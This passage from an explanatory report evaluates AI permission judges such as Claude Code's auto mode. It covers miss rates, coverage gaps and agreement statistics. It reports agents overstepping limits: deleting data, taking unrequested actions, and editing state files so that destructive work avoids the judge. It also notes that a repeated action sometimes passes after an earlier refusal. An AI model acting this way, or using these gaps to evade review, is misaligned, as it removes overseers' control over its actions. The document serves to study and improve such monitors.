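Counting blocks by session raises the same problem. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presented this as evidence that the judge was useful. But a judge that wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions will block at least one action in about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions each, even if no agent proposes anything dangerous. Someone would have to label each denial at Gusto as correct or mistaken to find out what the denials achieved.

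Prevalence also affects whether a stricter judge is worth having. At Anthropic's March rates, and again assuming 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, the first stage alone would block about 850 safe actions. Adding the second stage would reduce that to 40 but let through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is therefore worth having if one extra miss does less harm than about 780 wrong blocks. If each wrong block wasted half a minute, 780 of them would waste six and a half hours. Many misses would do less damage than that, but deleting a colleague's month of unmerged work would do much more. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, the second stage would prevent about 7,800 wrong blocks for each extra miss and would be easier to justify.

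### Dangerous actions that nobody labels

In daily use, people mostly investigate actions that the judge blocked or that someone complained about. If the evaluator in the 10,000-action example labels only the 48 blocks, she learns that 8 were right, but the two misses are among the 9,952 allowed actions she never examined. If a user reports one of them, she counts eight catches and one miss and calculates a miss rate of 11%, when the true rate is 20%. If nobody reports either, she calculates zero. Statisticians call this verification bias. It also makes the false-block rate look too high, because nearly all the safe actions she has labelled are ones the judge blocked.

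She could also label a random sample of the allowed actions, but when dangerous actions are rare, even a large sample gives little information about the miss rate. If she labels 1,000 of the 9,952, there is an 81% chance that she finds neither miss. Finding no misses in that sample would still be consistent with a danger rate of about 0.3%, or some 30 misses among all the allowed actions. Since the judge caught eight dangerous actions, 30 misses would mean a miss rate of 79%. So after labelling more than a thousand actions, she could not tell whether the judge was excellent or very poor.

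She can do better by sampling most heavily where misses are likely, for example among deletions, uploads and pushes. She then has to weight each labelled action by the number of actions it represents, or the estimate will be biased again. In auto mode, she can sample more of the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears. Auto mode missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions, and actions cleared this way made up about 10 of those 17 percentage points. If that pattern holds in ordinary use, about 60% of misses are among the 8% of actions that the second stage clears.

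Selection also affects the 52 overeager actions, since a person had noticed every one of them. If the actions people overlook are harder for a model to recognize too, the true miss rate is above 17%. But people may have flagged some actions because an earlier safeguard had let them through, which would make the set harder than average. We can't tell which effect is larger without labels on a sample of unflagged actions.

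A later Anthropic study has a similar limit. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged auto mode sessions, 2.4% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Because this rate covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions or what share of dangerous actions the judge missed.

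### Why AmPermBench found 81% of dangerous actions missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher miss rate for auto mode than Anthropic had ten days earlier. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in which the user's goal is clear but the permitted scope is not. BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists the four kinds of task: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build artifacts. Within each kind, the prompts differ in how precisely the user names the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting is.

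The agent's sessions produced 253 actions that changed something. According to BestHub, Claude Opus labelled these actions and people checked the labels. The gate allowed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. But 36.8% of all the actions never reached the judge, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode's fixed rules allow. Among the 160 actions the judge reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

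BestHub gives the overall counts, and together with these percentages they show where the misses occurred.

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the judge | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Allowed without review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Of the 115 misses, the judge made 64 and the fixed rules made 51. A perfect judge would still have left the gate with a miss rate of 36%. In general, if a share *c* of dangerous actions reaches a judge with miss rate *m*, the gate as a whole misses

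(1 − *c*) + *cm*.

Here *c* is 91 in 142, or 64%, and *m* is 70.3%, which gives an overall miss rate of 81%. A better judge model would not raise *c*, because *c* is the share of dangerous actions that the gate checks.

The coverage gap was widest in the artifact tasks, where the gate missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. The usual command-line tool was often unavailable, so the agent got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. How often this happens in practice depends on how often agents lack the right tool, and a test environment with missing tools will exaggerate it. Still, Ji and colleagues have shown that it is unsafe to assume dangerous actions go through the shell. Testing the judge alone can also make the whole system look less safe than it is, because other rules may stop actions the judge would have allowed. For example, according to Anthropic's *Choose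 a permission mode*, the judge does not by default review recognized commands to delete critical locations such as the whole home directory, which Claude Code handles separately.

Coverage explains the difference between the 81% and 70% miss rates. It cannot explain the difference between 70% and Anthropic's 17%, because the judge reviewed all the actions behind the 70%. Chance cannot explain it either, since 64 misses in 91 cases gives an interval of about 60% to 79%, far above the 9% to 30% for Anthropic's set. The most likely explanation is that the two sets contain different kinds of cases. Anthropic's came from real sessions in which a person had noticed that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues wrote every prompt to leave the scope of permission unclear, and misread consent was the main cause of the misses Anthropic examined.

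The breakdown in BestHub supports this explanation. The gate missed 94.4% of dangerous actions aimed at a single object but 77.6% of those aimed at a broad group. It blocked 9.2% of safe actions in low-risk settings but 34.8% in high-risk ones. It seems to have responded to how alarming an action looked, which is a poor guide to whether the user allowed it.

A judge's overall miss rate is an average across the kinds of dangerous action it screens, so both figures could be accurate for the same judge. If a fifth of the dangerous actions at a company resembled AmPermBench's and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the judge would miss about 28% overall. Nobody has published how common each kind is in ordinary use.

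In their abstract, Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's 0.4% and 17% as rates on production traffic. That is roughly right for the 0.4%, which came from employees' ordinary work, but the 17% came from the 52 selected actions. The 17% and the 81% were each measured on a particular set of difficult cases, though the abstract could lead a reader to take 17% as the rate in everyday use and 81% as the exception.

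AmPermBench tested auto mode as it was at the start of April 2026, before the judge's default model changed, so the 70.3% figure may be out of date. The coverage gap is more likely to persist because file edits are still exempt.

### Error rates measured since August

In August 2026, Anthropic published a miss rate from a much larger sample. In an experiment designed mainly to test human reviewers, the company replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 and missed 116, or 11%. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 13% if the cases were independent. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and the uncertainty is larger if it used only a few.

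This does not establish that the judge has improved since March. The new interval lies entirely within the 9% to 30% range for the old figure, and the cases are of a different kind. A dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task should be easier to block than an overeager action, which grows out of the user's request and may seem to be permitted by its wording. The experiment also produced no false-block rate, so we can't tell whether the judge achieved its 11% by blocking more actions overall, including safe ones.

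Sharma and colleagues measured both errors in September, with Sonnet 5 as the judge. They started from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and wrote tool calls that each task needed and others that it didn't. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. This requires changing the payment from 1,100 to 1,200, but not changing it to zero, reading a different file or checking the account balance. They got the agent to propose each call and recorded whether auto mode allowed it.

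Auto mode allowed 53.7% of the calls that the tasks did not need. Many of those calls were harmless, like the balance check, and auto mode is not meant to block them, so 53.7% is not a miss rate in the usual sense. Sharma and colleagues therefore weighted the calls by harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. With these weights, the share that auto mode allowed was 30.1%, with an interval of 26.1% to 34.4%. Tripling the weight of the most harmful group lowered that share only to 27.9%, so harmless reads do not account for most of it. A simple list that permitted every tool a task needed, with any arguments, scored 35.5%.

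Auto mode rarely blocked calls the agent was entitled to make for its tasks, refusing between 4 and 8 of 316 (1.3% to 2.5%) in each of three runs. The other four gates, which used the same judge model, refused 5% to 32% of these calls, but they allowed only 8% to 11% of the unneeded calls, measured by harm. The agent completed 89.0% of its tasks with auto mode on and 92.4% without it.

The way Sharma and colleagues presented the calls may have affected these results. They put the instruction to make each call in the agent's system prompt, which is separate from the user's messages, and gave the judge no earlier calls from the task. When they moved the instruction to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Allowing many of these actions is reasonable, because the user had now asked for them, but the change shows that measured error rates can depend heavily on where a test places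 its instructions.

When Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in October with a substitute judge model, it wrongly blocked four of the 102 safe twins, a rate of 3.9% with an interval of 1.5% to 9.7%. On SABER, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without any gate. The ungated agent ran in a different program with different tools, so the difference may not be due entirely to the gate.

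The rate of harmful outcomes depends on the agent as well as the gate. When Wu and colleagues switched the ungated agent's model from GLM-5.3-Flash to DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 19.7% to 52.7%. A cautious agent can therefore make a weak gate look safe, because the agent seldom proposes actions that the gate should block. The block rate also depends on whether one counts commands or tasks. On SABER, auto mode blocked 10.1% of the proposed commands but blocked at least one command in 48.6% of the tasks.

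Wu and colleagues did not run OpenAI's Auto-review on these tasks because, in Codex's default sandbox, most of the harmful actions would never have reached its judge. Auto-review's recall figures are therefore weak evidence about damage inside the project folder. If half of an agent's dangerous actions stayed inside the sandbox and the judge missed 9.7% of the rest, the system would let through about 55% in total, although the sandbox would limit how far the damage could spread.

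## What agreement statistics show and hide

Studies of model judges often report one number for how well a judge's verdicts match the reference labels, or how well two judges match each other. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of cases on which the two verdicts are the same. Like overall accuracy, it is high for almost any judge when dangerous actions are rare. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales* (1960), and several rivals followed. Most of them have the form

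(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that.

### How the coefficients define chance

The coefficients differ in how they calculate *p*ₑ. Let π be the share of actions labeled for blocking, *q* the share the judge blocks, and *r* the average of π and *q*.

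| Coefficient | Chance agreement, *p*ₑ |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | π*q* + (1 − π)(1 − *q*) |
| Fleiss' kappa | *r*² + (1 − *r*)² |
| PABAK | 1/2 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*r*(1 − *r*) |

For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own block rate but assigned verdicts at random. Joseph Fleiss's *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971) extended the idea to three or more raters, using one block rate for the whole group. Raw agreement, *p*ₒ, is then the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all cases. In the permission benchmark by Jing and colleagues, all three annotators agreed on 186 of 200 contexts. In each of the other 14, one of the three pairs agreed, so *p*ₒ is (186 + 14/3)/200, or 95.3%. About half the labels were "allow", which puts chance agreement at 50% and Fleiss' kappa at 0.91.

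Krippendorff's alpha, which Hayes and Krippendorff proposed as a standard measure in *Answering the call for a standard reliability measure for coding data* (2007), starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two raters, two verdicts and *n* cases, this gives

1 − (1 − 1/2*n*)(1 − *p*ₒ) / 2*r*(1 − *r*),

which is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa when *n* is large. Alpha also works when some verdicts are missing, which is convenient if judges sometimes time out.

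PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, comes from Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's *Bias, prevalence and kappa* (1993). It fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals 2*p*ₒ − 1, where *p*ₒ is raw agreement, and contains no more information than *p*ₒ.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived AC1 from a model in which a rater either knows the right answer or picks one of the two verdicts at random. Frequent guessing would spread the verdicts evenly, so Gwet treats lopsided verdicts as a sign that raters rarely guess. This makes AC1's chance agreement exactly 1 minus that of Fleiss' kappa. As blocks become rarer, chance agreement approaches 1 for Fleiss' kappa and 0 for AC1.

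### The same judge at two prevalences

The judge in the earlier example screens 10,000 actions, catches 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 40 safe ones. The table compares it with a judge that allows everything, then repeats the comparison with half the actions dangerous and each judge's error rates unchanged.

| | Working judge, 10 dangerous | Allows everything, 10 dangerous | Working judge, 5,000 dangerous | Allows everything, 5,000 dangerous |
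|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.58% | 99.90% | 89.8% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa and alpha | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.79 | −0.33 |
| PABAK | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When dangerous actions are rare, raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 all rank the useless judge, which allows everything, above the working judge, which misses 20% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones. AC1 does so because its model of guessing does not fit a gate. Under that model, a rater who guesses on 10% of cases gets 5% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe cases wrong. The model cannot produce the working judge's unequal error rates. The useless judge's verdicts are as lopsided as possible, which raises its AC1 score.

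Kappa ranks the two judges correctly, but it changes from 0.27 to 0.80 when only the mix of cases has changed. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, the first value is "fair" agreement and the second "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that those labels are inappropriate for AC1, whose values the same review considers not comparable with kappa's. Epidemiologists have long known how strongly kappa depends on prevalence, which *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* discussed in 1988. With *m* as the miss rate and *f* as the false-block rate, the dependence is

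κ = 2π(1 − π)(1 − *m* − *f*) / (π(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − π)).

Adding dangerous cases to the test set can raise kappa without improving the judge. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens) lists non-random sampling among the errors that can substantially bias estimated agreement. Test sets for gates are nearly always non-random, because their designers deliberately collect dangerous cases.

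Even at a fixed prevalence, judges with the same kappa can make very different errors. Suppose a second judge screens the same 10,000 actions, catches only 2 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 3 safe ones. Its kappa is also 0.27, but its miss rate is 80%, compared with 20% for the first judge. Kappa gives a miss and a false block equal weight, so the second judge's 37 fewer false blocks offset its six additional misses.

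The term 1 − *m* − *f* in the formula is Youden's J. It doesn't change with prevalence, and it is 0 for any judge that blocks dangerous and safe actions at the same rate. The working judge scores about 0.80 on both sets. But a judge that missed 0.4% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 20% of safe ones would also score about 0.80, while interrupting the user about 2,000 times in 10,000 actions. No single coefficient can replace the two error rates, because the number of interruptions worth accepting to prevent one accident depends on the setting.

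### High agreement with low kappa

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, which statisticians call a paradox. *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, a web tutorial, reproduces an example from Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) in which two pairs of raters each agree on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair that uses the two verdicts about equally and 0.32 for the pair that gives one verdict 85% to 90% of the time.

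Gwet gives a more extreme example, in which two raters classify 125 cases as plus or minus and agree on 118, or 94.4%. Fleiss' kappa is −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition, and AC1 is 0.94. But all 118 agreements are on plus. One rater chooses minus for two cases, and the other chooses it for five different cases. If minus meant "block", the two judges would have blocked seven actions between them without agreeing on any of them, and the negative kappa would describe them better than the AC1 of 0.94.

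*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) found the same pattern with real model judges. Three models decided whether a small chatbot had failed at tasks designed to trip it up. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11. Khandelwal attributes the low kappa to skew, since the judges marked 90% to 97% of the responses as failures. The study is tiny, and its percentages fit 30 responses instead of the stated 45. If there were 30, one judge passed one response, the other two passed three each, and no two judges passed the same one. The low kappa therefore reflects a real lack of agreement about which responses passed, but it is weak evidence of poor judgment, because two judges that each passed three of 30 responses at random would have no passes in common about 72% of the time.

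Replacing Cohen's kappa with a coefficient that stays high on skewed data does not solve this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports PABAK and AC1 instead because kappa is known to collapse on such data. Two people compared 100 pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and agreed on 96, for a PABAK of 0.92 and an AC1 of 0.958. They both preferred the plainer answer in only one of those 96 pairs, and in the other 95 they agreed on some other verdict. The coefficients therefore give almost no information about whether these two people would agree on which plain answers are better.

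An evaluator comparing two gate judges can avoid the problem by publishing four counts: actions that both judges blocked, that only the first blocked, that only the second blocked, and that both allowed. Readers can then calculate any agreement coefficient and see whether it depends on as few as three blocked actions.

### The gap on MT-Bench

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa on a far larger scale, using about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models on three text benchmarks. In MT-Bench, people choose between two chatbot answers or call a tie. JudgeBench labels answers by objective correctness, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

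On MT-Bench, each judge's exact match with the human labels was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

The paper's explanation for the size of the gap between an agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.48 does not fit its numbers. It describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, with chance agreement of about one third. Kappa would then be 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of (0.85 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or 0.71. That is impossible with balanced labels, because if people use three labels equally often, chance agreement is exactly one third, however often the judge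 uses each label. The paper also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they lower it.

More likely, the two figures cover different cases. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match only on comparisons that people did not label a tie, but they don't mention excluding ties from kappa. Suppose people call 20% of comparisons ties, while a judge never calls a tie and picks the human favourite in 85% of the other comparisons. Its exact match without ties is 85%. Over all the comparisons, it agrees with people 68% of the time, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47. If kappa also left out the ties, it would be 0.70. In this example, the correction for chance accounts for 15 points of the 38-point gap between exact match and kappa, and including the ties accounts for the other 23.

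Other results support this. Model judges seem reluctant to call ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. With chance agreement of one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, very close to Norman and colleagues' figure. RewardBench has no ties, and Norman and colleagues randomized the order of its answers, so kappa there should be about twice the exact-match rate, minus 1. GPT-5.4's exact-match rate of 0.940 predicts a kappa of 0.880, and the reported kappa was 0.879.

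Norman and colleagues are right to recommend publishing a chance-corrected figure next to raw agreement, but the gap of 33 to 41 points between the two probably reflects mostly how judges handle ties. The team plans to release every verdict, which would let others recalculate both figures on the same cases. Tests of judges that screen actions could have the same problem if some reviews end without a usable verdict, and one statistic leaves those reviews out while another counts them as blocks.

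Ties may also explain why the 21 judges' scores are so close together on MT-Bench, where they range from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. In the invented example, a judge that matched people on every comparison except the ties would still reach only 0.67. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. If rankings change this much between two tests of text, neither ranking is a good reason to choose a particular model to screen shell commands.

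### Disagreement between judges about safety

Agreement between judges also depends on what they are judging. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge chatbot responses on six yes-or-no criteria. In one group, 300 English requests were for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as assessing someone for a credit card. A second group of 56 concerned overt harms such as violence and crime. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the six judges, with raw agreement in brackets.

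| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| The response is safe | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| It is helpful | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| It refuses the request | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| It gives enough warnings | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| It explains its answer | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| It handles cultural details well | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

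Raw agreement on helpfulness was 90% in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 for regulated advice and 0.78 for the other group. The judges called nearly all the regulated advice helpful, so their verdicts give little evidence of whether they can tell helpful responses from unhelpful ones. Some of these coefficients depend on only a few verdicts. An alpha of 0.40 with 99.8% agreement implies that only three or four of about 1,800 verdicts on regulated advice were "refused", so changing one verdict could change alpha substantially.

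The alpha of −0.04 for safety has a different cause. One of the six judges applied a different standard from the rest, which a single coefficient for all six does not show. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the ground that a chatbot should not give it. Across English and five translations, Haiku matched the other judges on 45% of safety verdicts, while the other five matched one another on about 93%, calculated from the published averages.

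The majority verdict could be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no reference labels to check it against, but they examined some verdicts by hand. In one case, a chatbot had predicted a woman's credit score without explanation or warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the response safe, and a human annotator disagreed. The researchers found that this judge often failed to detect missing warnings.

Judges will probably agree more about whether a command is obviously destructive than about whether the user gave permission. An agreement coefficient from a test set full of destructive commands would be a poor guide to how well they agree about permission. Evaluators should report agreement separately for each kind of case, along with the number of blocks each figure is based on.

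### Human agreement as a pass mark

Many studies consider a judge good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The MT-Bench paper considered GPT-4's 85% agreement with human experts strong partly because the experts agreed with one another only 81% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a formal test. Three people and 54 models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. The people's average kappa with one another was 0.801. A model passed if its scores correlated well with the people's and its kappa with them was not clearly lower than 0.801. The paper classed 23 of the 27 models that passed as "human-like" and the other four, which agreed with the people unusually well, as "super-consistent".

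The boundary between the two classes is fragile because it depends on the spread among just three kappas, one for each pair of people. One model with a kappa of 0.804 counted as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counted as human-like. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a super-consistent judge could be either more reliable than people or too simple in its judgments.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose half the cases in a test are dangerous, and each reviewer gets a random 10% of cases wrong, independently of the others. Two reviewers then agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64. A judge that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.80. When errors are independent, a good judge should easily exceed the level of agreement between people.

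If reviewers make the same mistakes, a pass mark for agreement with them can reject the better judge. For example, reviewers might label 200 actions, half of them dangerous. In 30 of the dangerous cases, the user's wording sounds like permission but isn't, and every reviewer allows the action. They judge the other 170 correctly. A judge that makes the same 30 mistakes has a kappa of 1 with the reviewers, even though it misses 30% of the dangerous actions. A judge that gets all 200 right agrees with them on only 170, so its kappa is 0.70 and it fails a pass mark of 0.80.

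People and models could plausibly share such mistakes at a gate, because they read the same loose phrases. Even Jing and colleagues' careful annotators accepted an approval that was questionable only under the formal rules. When the MT-Bench researchers showed people GPT-4 verdicts that differed from their own, the people called the verdicts reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those willing to change may have been correcting a mistake and others deferring to a confident answer, and agreement figures can't separate the two.

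High human agreement shows that a question is clear enough for people to answer consistently, but checking whether their answer is right requires evidence from outside the group. An evaluator can check the effects of a command by running it, as Wu and colleagues did with their paired tasks. For consent, the best evidence usually comes from the user who gave the instruction. If she explains what she meant "clean up old branches" to cover before she sees the judge's verdict, her answer is better evidence than agreement among three strangers reading the transcript.

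## Whether one judge repeats its own verdicts

A judge can disagree with itself as well as with people and other judges. Researchers use "consistency" for three checks: running the same prompt again, rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and giving the same cases to a different judge. Each check exposes a different source of error, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

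Whether a judge repeats its verdicts also depends on what counts as the same judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a model version together with its prompt template, scoring instructions, sampling settings, output parser and serving system, so changing any of these makes a new judge. By that definition, auto mode has had at least two judges since March, because Anthropic changed both the model and the policy.

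### The same prompt run again

Developers often try to remove random variation by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) did both and ran four judges of chatbot answers ten times on identical inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall, but all of those changes came from roughly one comparison in eight, where it changed about 40% of its verdicts. The likely cause is that cloud providers process many customers' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic and can change a close decision, though Ayyagari did not test this explanation.

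Sharma and colleagues ran auto mode three times on the same tool calls, and any two runs gave the same verdict on 95.4% to 95.9% of them. Auto mode allowed a little over half of the calls, so kappa between runs was about 0.9. The harm-weighted share of unneeded calls that it allowed stayed between 30.1% and 30.9%, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. One run was therefore enough to estimate the overall score, but individual verdicts were less consistent. In one repeat, auto mode allowed 80 calls that it had rightly refused the first time, or about 6% of its correct refusals, so an agent that proposed the same action again would sometimes have succeeded.

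Blocks are rare in ordinary traffic, so repeat agreement, like any raw agreement figure, can be high even if the judge seldom repeats its blocks. Even 95% agreement would be poor. The share of blocked actions that the judge blocks again is more informative.

Even the totals can change between runs. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a bare decision on the same 160 permission contexts in three runs, with some randomness in its sampling. It allowed 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden operations, and 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 lawful ones. A developer who saw only the second run would have reported that the judge never allowed a forbidden operation. The judge allowed the most forbidden operations and the most lawful ones in the same run, so its errors within a run were probably not independent. Each run may have used one random seed for all its requests, which could shift many close decisions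 in the same direction.

### The same instruction in other words

Rerunning a prompt doesn't show how its wording affects the verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read an agent's whole session and call it safe or unsafe. They rewrote the safety policy in three ways: rearranging its sentences, replacing words with others of equal force ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and moving exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. Three annotators checked that the rewrites preserved the meaning. Some verdicts would have changed even with the same wording, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed on identical reruns from the rate after rewriting.

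| Judge | Verdicts changed on identical reruns | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Extra changes, moved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would look nearly as sensitive to wording as Gemini 3 Flash, though most of its verdict changes were noise. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, almost never changed its verdict on a rerun, so a test that only repeated the prompt would have missed its sensitivity to wording.

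The placement of exceptions in a policy matters for a gate like Anthropic's because its soft-deny rules depend on listed exceptions. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that moving an exception may change which rule stands out, even if the policy's meaning stays the same. They also chose more ambiguous sessions than their main benchmark contains, so an ordinary mix of sessions might produce fewer changes. Under a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to the most sensitive, so developers need to run this test on their own policy. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that calling the same model a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist" also seemed to change how strict it was.

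When Sharma and colleagues paraphrased the users' requests but kept every name and amount, auto mode's verdicts matched its original ones 93.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% when they repeated the requests unchanged.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, an agent had rightly refused an illegal request, yet a judge called the session unsafe on all three reruns. The judge changed its verdict to safe only when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception. Norman and colleagues likewise found two text judges that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favored answers in a particular position.

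### Splitting the variance of verdicts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a set of scores. Suppose a judge rules on every case under every wording of its instructions, and an evaluator records 1 for a block and 0 for an allow. The verdict on case *c* under wording *w* is then

*X*_cw = μ + ν_c + ν_w + ν_cw,e

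where μ is the average block rate and the other terms are departures from it. The variance of the verdicts splits in the same way:

σ²(*X*) = σ²_c + σ²_w + σ²_cw,e.

The first component, σ²_c, comes from differences among the cases, which a judge should respond to. The second, σ²_w, is large if some wordings produce more blocks overall than others. The last combines effects of wording on particular cases with random variation between runs. To separate those two, an evaluator needs several runs per case and wording. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that an evaluator cannot compute a design's noise floor from one run. Varying the judge model as well adds a component for judges and one for each interaction involving judges.

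A gate normally uses one wording, so the relevant coefficient is

Φ = σ²_c / (σ²_c + σ²_w + σ²_cw,e).

It is 1 if every wording gives the same verdicts. Averaging over *n* wordings would divide the last two components by *n*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes how researchers use such projections to compare designs before paying for them. Adding more cases makes the estimates more precise but does not make a judge less sensitive to wording.

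Φ also depends on which actions the test includes. In an invented example, a judge rules on 200 actions under two wordings. It blocks 80 under both, allows 100 under both, and blocks the other 20 only under the stricter wording. The three components are 0.201, 0.005 and 0.045, so Φ is 0.80. If the evaluator adds 1,000 harmless actions that the judge always allows, Φ rises to 0.88, even though the judge's verdict still changes with the wording on the same 20 actions.

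### Why one judge under one prompt is not enough

Some reliability coefficients need only a single set of verdicts and no reference labels, which makes them easy to obtain and tempting to use. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading they can be. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims the answer might contain, so the correct label for every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim present or absent. It gave readable output for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its labels for these were wrong.

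Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient from 1937 that measures how consistently the items in a test rank whatever the test scores:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²)

where *K* is the number of claims, *p*ⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing claim *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. It is high when answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others. A gate's developer could calculate it from a judge's answers to a checklist about each action, such as whether the action is reversible and whether the user named its target.

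KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's labels and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how widely the answers differed in quality. A judge wrong 20% of the time scored about the same as one wrong 10% of the time, because the less accurate judge was tested on more varied answers.

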